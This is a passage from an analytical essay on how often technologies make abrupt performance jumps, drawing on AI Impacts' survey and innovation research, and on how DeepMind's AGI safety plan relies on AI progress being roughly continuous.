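Using the logarithm gives the larger jump each time, whereas for rising metrics such as bridge spans it gives the smaller one. An exponential decline levels off, so it takes longer to reach a new low than a straight line, which keeps falling at the same rate and eventually gives a negative journey time.

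Gagarin's flight shows the difference best. He cut the record for circling the world by 31 hours. The record had been falling by about six hours a year, and he was only a year ahead of that straight line. But he also went around the world about 18 times as fast as the previous record-holder, which put him far ahead of a trend based on how often the record time had usually halved. Sempere thought an exponential or hyperbolic curve fitted these records better than a straight line.

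His data were good only for 1870 to 1961, so he was most confident about the jump in 1931. The two largest jumps are the least certain, because they are based on a few early voyages. He also looked at yacht races and the crossing times of Atlantic liners between 1833 and 1952, and found no jumps in either.

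## Performance jumps counted in innovation research

Researchers in management and marketing have also looked for jumps in technology, mostly to help companies prepare for them. In *On the definition and measurement of technological discontinuities*, Ehrnberg (1995) noted that established firms often have severe difficulty adjusting to a new technology, and that a mature industry may start to behave like a young one again.

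The studies below define a jump in ways that range from any improvement in the best product on sale to an advance that leaves older technologies unable to compete. Unlike AI Impacts, none of them measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate.

### Steps in the best product on sale

Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined the theory that technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly as they attract researchers and money, and slowly again as they near their limits. *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004) used performance data for 23 technologies. In their 2005 article, which covered 14 technologies in four markets, they found that performance rose in steps, with little improvement between them, instead of along a single S-curve.

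*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) estimated the size and frequency of performance jumps in 25 technologies across six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. In each market, they tracked the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps or energy per kilogram for batteries.

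The researchers chose these markets for their long records and variety, not because anyone had suggested they contained jumps. This avoids the main bias in AI Impacts' collection. But the sample includes only technologies that reached the market, so it can't represent cases like nuclear weapons.

They defined a step as any improvement, however small, in the best product on sale that used a given technology. In years without a better product, performance stayed flat. Such a record always looks like a staircase because companies release products at particular moments. The existence of steps is therefore weak evidence of abrupt progress, and their size and timing are more informative.

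The paper gives an average step and an average wait for each technology. The median of these averages is a step of about 68% and a wait of about 4.5 years, but the range is wide:

- Incandescent lamps improved by about 12% every 20 years.
- Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months.
- Fibre optics became about nine times as fast every two years.

These averages are estimates from a statistical model that combines each technology's own history with the histories of the others. They don't show how much individual steps varied, so a technology whose steps were small on average may still have had a very large one.

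The researchers tested their model by predicting the last five years of each record, from 2005 to 2009, and compared it with several alternatives, the simplest of which assumed no improvement. The table shows the median error on a logarithmic scale when each method used only past performance.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Steps and waits | 0.20 |
| No improvement | 0.24 |
| Three kinds of S-curve | 0.27 to 0.31 |
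| Exponential growth | 0.45 |

A forecast of no improvement worked better than any of the smooth curves. This is good evidence that the waits between jumps were long enough to matter to a forecaster, at least over five years.

The advantage of the step model itself is less certain. When the researchers added information such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors, the step model's median error fell to 0.13, compared with an error of 0.30 for the best smooth curve. But when they measured errors as a percentage of performance, exponential growth and two of the S-curves did as well as the step model.

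Smooth laws also failed to describe the speed of progress. Under Kryder's law, the density of magnetic storage doubles every 13 months, but the researchers found that each doubling had taken about 28 months. Only fibre optics and wireless data transfer came close to the 18-month doubling of Moore's law for computer chips. A forecaster who took either law as the normal rate for other technologies would expect too much ordinary progress and might overlook real jumps.

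The paper also found that newer technologies tended to improve in larger and more frequent steps than older ones. Technologies with more competitors improved in smaller and less frequent steps, perhaps because the competitors split a limited supply of money and researchers.

The evidence on whether a long pause leads to a large advance is mixed. Technologies with longer pauses generally had smaller advances, with a correlation of −0.32. But once the analysis controlled for age, competition and other factors, technologies with longer past pauses had somewhat larger advances.

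These figures imply that a technology with the median wait of 4.5 years has about a 22% chance of a step in any one year. This base rate covers improvements of any size, however, and most of them may have been ordinary.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used a stricter test, counting only improvements of more than about 26% between one year's data and the next. It found 270 such advances in 2,449 years of records, a rate of about 11% a year, but all 204 of its measures concern electronic components.

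### Advances that older technologies cannot match

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson used a much more demanding definition in two well-known studies. As Park and Magee describe it in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016), the innovation must depart significantly from the knowledge behind incremental improvements. It must also bring such a large advantage in price or performance that older technologies can't compete, however much firms increase their scale or refine their designs.

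Tushman and Anderson's 1986 study covered airlines, cement and minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of the time. Their 1990 study followed cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982.

Tushman and Anderson were more interested in what such advances do to an industry than in how often they occur. According to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, their 1986 study distinguished advances that let firms use their existing skills from advances that made those skills nearly useless. They expected the first kind to strengthen established firms and the second to bring in new ones. The results supported their hypotheses, although the airline industry had no advances of the second kind.

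The 1990 study described a cycle in which a breakthrough starts a period of competition between several designs. One of them becomes the standard, and firms then make small improvements to it until the next breakthrough. Sales always peaked after the standard design emerged.

The original breakthrough never became the standard design, and the standard always lagged the best performance the industry had achieved. Surveys that follow records, as most of AI Impacts' trends do, may therefore date a jump well before most buyers see the benefit, and the product they eventually buy may not be the one that set the record.

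These studies do not provide a base rate for technology in general. Together they cover only four industries, and the definition has no fixed threshold. Whether an older technology can still compete depends on costs, prices and what customers want, as well as on the size of the technical advance.

The Great Eastern, one of AI Impacts' ten events, would fail Tushman and Anderson's test because it did not displace smaller ships on the Atlantic. In an industry where firms compete closely on price, a fairly small cost saving could pass the test without being a jump of even ten years' progress.

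Other innovation researchers have suggested numerical thresholds. Park and Magee cite a 1998 definition by Rice and colleagues, who looked for innovations that could improve performance five to ten times and cut costs by 30% to 50%. Their examples included General Motors' hybrid vehicle and General Electric's digital X-ray. Because this definition depends on what an innovation could achieve, researchers can apply it before the results are known, but a list of innovations that meet it would not show how many produced a jump.

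### Breakthroughs in patents

Park and Magee doubted that anyone had shown a statistically reliable jump in performance. They cited studies in which every field examined had improved exponentially over the long term. They also argued that if a field is improving quickly and some of its records are missing, two distant data points can look like a sudden leap.

Missing records can make progress look like a sudden jump, as they did for optical fibre in AI Impacts' survey, but they are a much less convincing explanation for the jump in nuclear weapons.

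Long-term exponential growth doesn't rule out jumps either. As M'Hamdi and Jeong point out, a few large gains can produce the same average growth rate as many small ones.

Instead of performance, Park and Magee looked for sudden changes in the knowledge behind a technology. They represented a field as a network in which each patent is a point and each citation of an earlier patent is a link. They then tried five ways of scoring the patents and recommended this one:

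score = persistence × paths / (1 + citations + paths)

Persistence measures how much of a patent's knowledge survives in later patents. Paths is the number of separate lines of development that meet in the patent, and citations is the number of earlier patents in the field that it cites. Dividing by citations keeps a patent from scoring highly just because it cites many earlier patents.

The researchers first tested the score on simulated networks of 600 to 30,000 patents. They added an artificial breakthrough to each network, a patent that combined two lines of knowledge and strongly influenced later patents. The score ranked this patent among the top three 96% to 99% of the time.

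The researchers gave the artificial breakthrough the same qualities that raise the score, so that result shows only that the score can find such a patent in a large network. It doesn't show that real breakthroughs have those qualities.

Park and Magee also tried the score on real patents for magnetic storage. Earlier studies had identified the giant magnetoresistance sensor, which reads data from magnetic disks, as a breakthrough. Park and Magee selected three patents to represent it and reported that their score ranked them highly. This is better evidence, but it comes from a single famous case and does not show how often the score would also pick out patents that were not breakthroughs.

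A ranking of patents can't provide a base rate without a threshold, because even a field with perfectly steady progress has a highest-ranked patent. Park and Magee regard every patent as a small break with earlier knowledge, so the number of breaks would depend entirely on how strong one had to be to count.

Patents and performance records can also point to different events. Magnetic storage patents include a recognised breakthrough, but Sood and colleagues found that the technology's performance usually rose in small, frequent steps. Their average may hide a larger step when the new sensor arrived, so the two results may not conflict. Still, a new principle can allow many years of ordinary improvement without causing a jump when it first appears.

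A search for new knowledge in patents can also miss a large jump in performance. Grace suspected that engineers could have built the Paris Gun earlier. If so, such a search might have found nothing unusual about it.

### Why a step is usually not a jump

A technology can advance entirely in steps and still never depart from its long-term trend. On a logarithmic scale, its average growth rate is:

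growth rate = average step / average wait

Dividing the average step by this rate gives the average wait. An average step after an average wait therefore represents exactly as many years of progress as have passed, so it is a jump of zero years under AI Impacts' formula.

A step counts as a jump only if it is larger than usual for its technology or comes sooner than usual. The table shows how large a step would need to be after an average wait. The last two columns are approximations, calculated by applying AI Impacts' exponential formula to the averages in Sood and colleagues' paper.

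| Technology | Average wait (years) | Average improvement | Improvement needed for a 10-year jump | Improvement needed for a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 19.7 | 1.12 times | 1.18 times | 1.9 times |
| Galvanic batteries | 5.7 | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 520 times |
| LED lamps | 3.6 | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 16,000 times |
| LCD monitors | 3.3 | 1.6 times | 7.5 times | 6.6 million times |
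| Magnetic storage | 1.3 | 1.4 times | 23 times | 2 trillion times |
| Fibre optics | 1.9 | 8.9 times | 1 million times | over 10⁵¹ times |

Incandescent lamps would make a large jump if they became nearly twice as efficient in one step. An equally large jump is practically impossible for most of the other technologies. Fibre optics had some of the biggest steps in the sample, but it is the least likely to be counted as making a jump because steps that big were normal for it.

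A survey that defined jumps by a fixed ratio, as Rice and colleagues do, would find most of them in fast-moving fields, because a fivefold improvement equals less than six years of progress in magnetic storage but about 290 years in incandescent lamps.

The 22% yearly chance of a step is compatible with AI Impacts' average rate of 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps, because nearly all steps could fall far short of a century's progress. Neither figure confirms or refutes the other. Comparing them directly would require measuring each step in Sood and colleagues' data against the trend before it.

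## What the base rates have been used to argue about AI

Google DeepMind has used AI Impacts' survey to support part of its plan for making advanced AI safe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assumed "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort.

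Shah and colleagues' plan depends on progress being approximately continuous. If it is, developers can test their safety measures on each generation of systems, correct mistakes as abilities grow, and concentrate on abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale. If AI instead went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues thought they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

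The plan can work despite occasional surprises if they affect only narrow skills. It also requires that systems not go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in a single step.

### The argument from effort

Shah and colleagues gave a general reason to expect few large jumps in AI:

1. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on improving general AI abilities, and thousands of researchers work on the problem.
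2. With so much effort, research divides into many streams that work on smaller problems.
3. A jump in one of these smaller problems will often not cause a jump in overall ability.
4. Researchers look for the easiest improvements first, so it becomes harder to find one insight that causes a large jump even in a smaller problem.
5. A large jump in general AI ability is therefore unlikely.

The third step covers two situations. If a system needs all its parts to work well together, solving one problem still leaves the system limited by the others. If progress on one problem can make up for slow progress on another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions. Shah and colleagues expected these contributions to be at least partly independent, so their ups and downs would tend to cancel out.

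To see how strong this effect can be, suppose overall progress is the sum of 100 parts that each improve by one unit a year. If one part suddenly makes a century's progress, the total rises by 100 units, which is only one year of overall progress. Even a jump in one part as big as the one from nuclear weapons, about 6,800 years of progress, would put the total only 68 years ahead.

The protection is much weaker if one part matters more than the rest. If a single part accounts for half of all progress, a 100-year jump in that part moves the whole field 50 years ahead.

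Shah and colleagues then checked their reasoning against the outside view, an estimate based on how often something happened in similar past cases. They cited AI Impacts' extensive search for abrupt progress and took the base rate of such progress to be relatively low.

They made an exception for a paradigm shift, a fundamental change in how researchers approach a field. Such a shift could create a new set of problems and a very different rate of progress, and they would have to rethink their whole analysis. They thought one was unlikely because most of the money and expertise was in the current approach and they knew of no mature rival. They also thought a new training method within that approach was unlikely to cause a jump, but did not rule it out.

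The exception is large, since several of the ten events in AI Impacts' survey involved a new kind of technology, such as nuclear instead of chemical explosives, or a telegraph cable instead of ships. Grace left open how often new kinds of technology cause jumps. She expected narrow, uneven trends to average out into smoother broad ones, much as Shah and colleagues did. But she also noted that a narrow trend can improve steadily until it overtakes the broad record, which then changes direction sharply, as when rockets overtook other ways of reaching high altitudes.

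### Whether the survey supports a low base rate

Shah and colleagues cited two AI Impacts pages, one for the search and another for the conclusion that jumps are rare. The second is an early discussion of abrupt progress in AI from February 2018, before AI Impacts had finished the survey. The DeepMind paper's reference list gives the page's original date, but the text cites it as a 2020 work, so a reader could easily assume that the low base rate came from the completed survey.

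Grace later came to believe that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This is compatible with a fairly low base rate, but it gives less support to the "extremely low" rate on the 2018 page.

Whether the rate is low also depends on the question being asked. At the survey's average yearly rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump over a decade. At the rate since 1800, the chance is about 3%. These figures are appropriate for a developer planning for the next few generations of systems, and both are low.

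The 14% of progress made in large, robust jumps is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether AI will suddenly pass some dangerous level of ability. Even if AI Impacts' choice of trends makes all these figures too high, a risk of a few per cent could matter a great deal to a safety plan.

The survey also provides little direct evidence for the argument from effort. Two of the argument's main ideas are that jumps are rarer when people work harder to improve a metric and that progress is smoother when a metric depends on more parts. Grace listed both as unanswered questions. She found it intuitive that the energy density of fuel might be jumpier than engine power, and engine power jumpier than the speed of cars. But the eight trends she classed as related to basic physics were not especially jumpy, which counts somewhat against this intuition.

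Shah and colleagues' description of the survey as a search through metrics that people were trying to improve is only loosely true. AI Impacts excluded metrics that nobody cared about, but it included the altitude record, which the Paris Gun broke as a by-product of shelling meant to frighten a distant city. None of the six trends in overall product performance had a large jump, which fits the argument that jumps are less likely where people have already put in a lot of effort, but the sample is small. Nuclear weapons fit the argument less well, because an enormous research programme produced one of the largest jumps. However, nobody seems to have put comparable effort into explosives beforehand, whereas AI has attracted heavy investment for years.

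If sustained effort makes jumps rarer, the survey's overall rate is too high for AI, and DeepMind's conclusion has stronger support than the figures indicate. The survey data can't be used to check this because they include no separate rate for fields with heavy, sustained investment.

The survey's results are also easy to remember as more one-sided than they were. A reader who reviewed Grace's post on the online forum LessWrong was surprised by how many jumps it reported. Over two years, the reader had come to remember the survey as finding almost none, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception. The reader also thought forecasters had already learned most of what they could about AI timelines from past trends. A specialist in the subject disagreed, saying that hardly anyone had studied such trends.

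### The base rate in replies to other arguments

AI Impacts used the rarity of jumps both as a starting estimate and to answer several arguments that AI would be an exception. Shah and colleagues cited its conclusion that these arguments were weak.

One argument for a sudden jump in AI is that intelligence may depend on a simple idea that researchers could discover in a single step. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are still rare. Another argument is that once developers have built one advanced system, they can cheaply make a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replied that the same is true of almost every product. For example, a new audio player can spread to many computers, but it usually replaces a slightly worse one that many people already have.

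A third argument for expecting a large jump in AI is that machines' skills are uneven. A machine may have to match people at every part of a job before it can replace them, and by then it may be far better at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that the same thing should happen whenever one type of system replaces another, so if large jumps are rare, this process can't cause them often.

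The completed survey weakens that reply, because Grace explains the first non-stop Atlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile by much the same process. AI Impacts said in 2018 that it would reconsider its reply if it found it had missed a pattern of such jumps. Two of the ten events are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to look for one.

Shah and colleagues considered thresholds the most convincing argument for a future jump. Their example was prompting a language model to reason step by step, which helps only once the model is large enough. They added that performance with this method still improves smoothly as models grow, and that thresholds exist in other fields where jumps are rare. The Atlantic records are less reassuring, because a threshold helps to explain two of the ten events.

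### Sempere's estimate for AI

Sempere is one of the few people to have used a survey of jumps to estimate a probability for AI. His general estimate was a 10% chance that a technology would have a large, robust jump and, if it did, a 1% chance per year of the jump happening. For AI, he raised these to 30% and about 2%.

| | Chance of ever having a large, robust jump | Yearly chance if it does | Overall chance per year | Overall chance in ten years |
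|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in general | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| AI | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The ten-year figures follow from his estimates if the yearly chance stays constant. His adjustment makes a jump in any given year six times as likely.

He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way. He drew on his experience as a forecaster and on other knowledge of AI, including the possibility that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had been a jump. He expected the estimate to change substantially if he thought about it more, and said it might apply only while humans did the research.

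The AI Impacts team member who replied to his survey suggested that if AI is a broad category like robotics, the relevant rate might be the share of promising categories in which AI Impacts had found a jump. That share was about 43% in the overlap between the two surveys. But the team member was unsure whether this was the right approach to AI safety, because many jumps would be harmless. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

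The commenter who had found 24% reasonable for a field's whole history thought the chance of a jump around human-level AI was much lower. That question concerns one particular part of the trend, so even a 5% chance there would be compatible with 24% overall. Three further considerations pushed the commenter well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility of being wrong:

- Researchers had worked on AI for about 60 years, so they had probably found many of the easier improvements.
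- Nobody could point to a likely cause of a future jump, whereas people might have foreseen the jumps from nuclear weapons and spaceflight.
- The AI jump under discussion seemed much larger than the ones Sempere had counted.

The absence of a known cause is the most debatable of these. In 1930, before physicists thought nuclear weapons possible, nobody could have pointed to a likely cause of that jump either.

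### Whether a jump in spending counts

Sempere's remark about GPT-3 led to a disagreement over what to count. One commenter thought the model was a clear example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had noticed that language models improved predictably with scale, built a much larger one, and got roughly the result it expected. The commenter thought any jump was in how much the company had invested.

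Someone else replied that the researchers' expectations were irrelevant, and that the relevant facts were how far GPT-3 had improved on the previous best perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and how long its training had taken.

Sempere pointed to the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The previous largest language model, released four months earlier, had 17 billion. He thought this jump might have broken the earlier exponential trend. But the largest model he listed for 2018 had 340 million parameters, so the record had already grown fiftyfold in at most two years before GPT-3. At that rate, AI Impacts' exponential formula puts GPT-3 less than a year ahead of the trend.

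Another participant noted that several jumps in AI Impacts' survey had come from sudden increases in investment. The first commenter agreed, but wanted to treat these jumps separately from others because forecasters can study investment on its own. As a test, the commenter imagined a secret American project that had cost about $1 trillion, when the largest known AI projects cost around $100 million. Spending ten thousand times as much would put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power at the time.

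The result depends on the assumed trend. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that slower rate, a ten-thousandfold increase equals 6.6 years of progress. They also cite growth in training costs of 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase in spending would equal about 10.5 years of growth, so the secret project could narrowly count as a moderate jump.

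AI Impacts' method counts any jump in a metric, whatever caused it. Shah and colleagues assumed only that ability would not jump relative to computing power, data and research effort. They explicitly allowed that AI systems might automate AI research and cause a large jump relative to time. Research effort would also have increased in that case, so their assumption could still hold.

AI could therefore make a jump that AI Impacts would count as a century of progress at the earlier rate without violating DeepMind's assumption. For the same reason, a low rate of jumps over calendar time is only indirect evidence for the assumption. Historical data on progress per dollar or per researcher would be a better test, but AI Impacts did not collect any.

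### Smooth charts and surprised people

Gwern, a writer on technology and statistics, questioned whether these base rates mattered for AI risk. In a comment on Sempere's survey, he argued that even the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic could be called continuous, since some number connected with them rose smoothly. He added that a few specialists may have watched that number rise, but this did little to help everyone else, because even the specialists didn't know what it would lead to.

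He suggested asking whether the effects were abrupt for other large groups and for how they made decisions. Progress in large ships, for example, may have looked very different to the Aztecs than to European shipbuilders.

Sempere replied that he had not set out to find smooth curves. He added that radar, one of his 12 big jumps, would also pass Gwern's test, because German submarines became much less effective after its deployment.

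Gwern's objection is a good reason not to treat the base rate of jumps as a base rate of surprises. The Great Eastern was a very large jump that had little effect on most people, while penicillin greatly improved treatment for syphilis without producing a jump in AI Impacts' data. The surveys are still useful, because a government that follows the right metric can prepare for fast, steady progress, and the surveys help show how often a forecast of steady progress would fail.

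### Applying the measure to current AI

The survey found no jumps in its only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and Grace thought two were too few to show whether AI was typical. The rough check below applies simple arithmetic to more recent data and is not a published finding.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, raised the record score from 130.0 to 135.9. That gain equaled less than two years of earlier progress. It would have equaled ten years only if the record had been rising by less than 0.6 points a year.

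The index has since risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a new model would need to gain about 150 points at once to be ten years ahead of the trend, roughly 25 times the gain from o1-preview. A large jump would require about 1,500 points.

Some tests are too new for this calculation. ARC-AGI-3, in which AI systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, came out in March 2026, so it has no long-term trend to depart from. Its scores also can't exceed 100%. Once the best score on such a test is rising by more than 10 percentage points a year, even a perfect result can't be ten years ahead of a linear trend.

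A reader of Grace's post suggested measuring jumps against the general pace of technological progress instead of calendar years. The reader suspected that recent technologies would then show more jumps, including AlexNet.

Even a dramatic change in what AI can do may represent only a few years of progress. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a language model went from guessing on a task to getting more than 90% right in one step. Two were GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to mislead language models. Both followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 1.7 years.

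AI can progress quickly without a jump in the trend. If an index rises by 15 points every year, each new record is on trend, even if the newest systems can do things that no system could do a year earlier.
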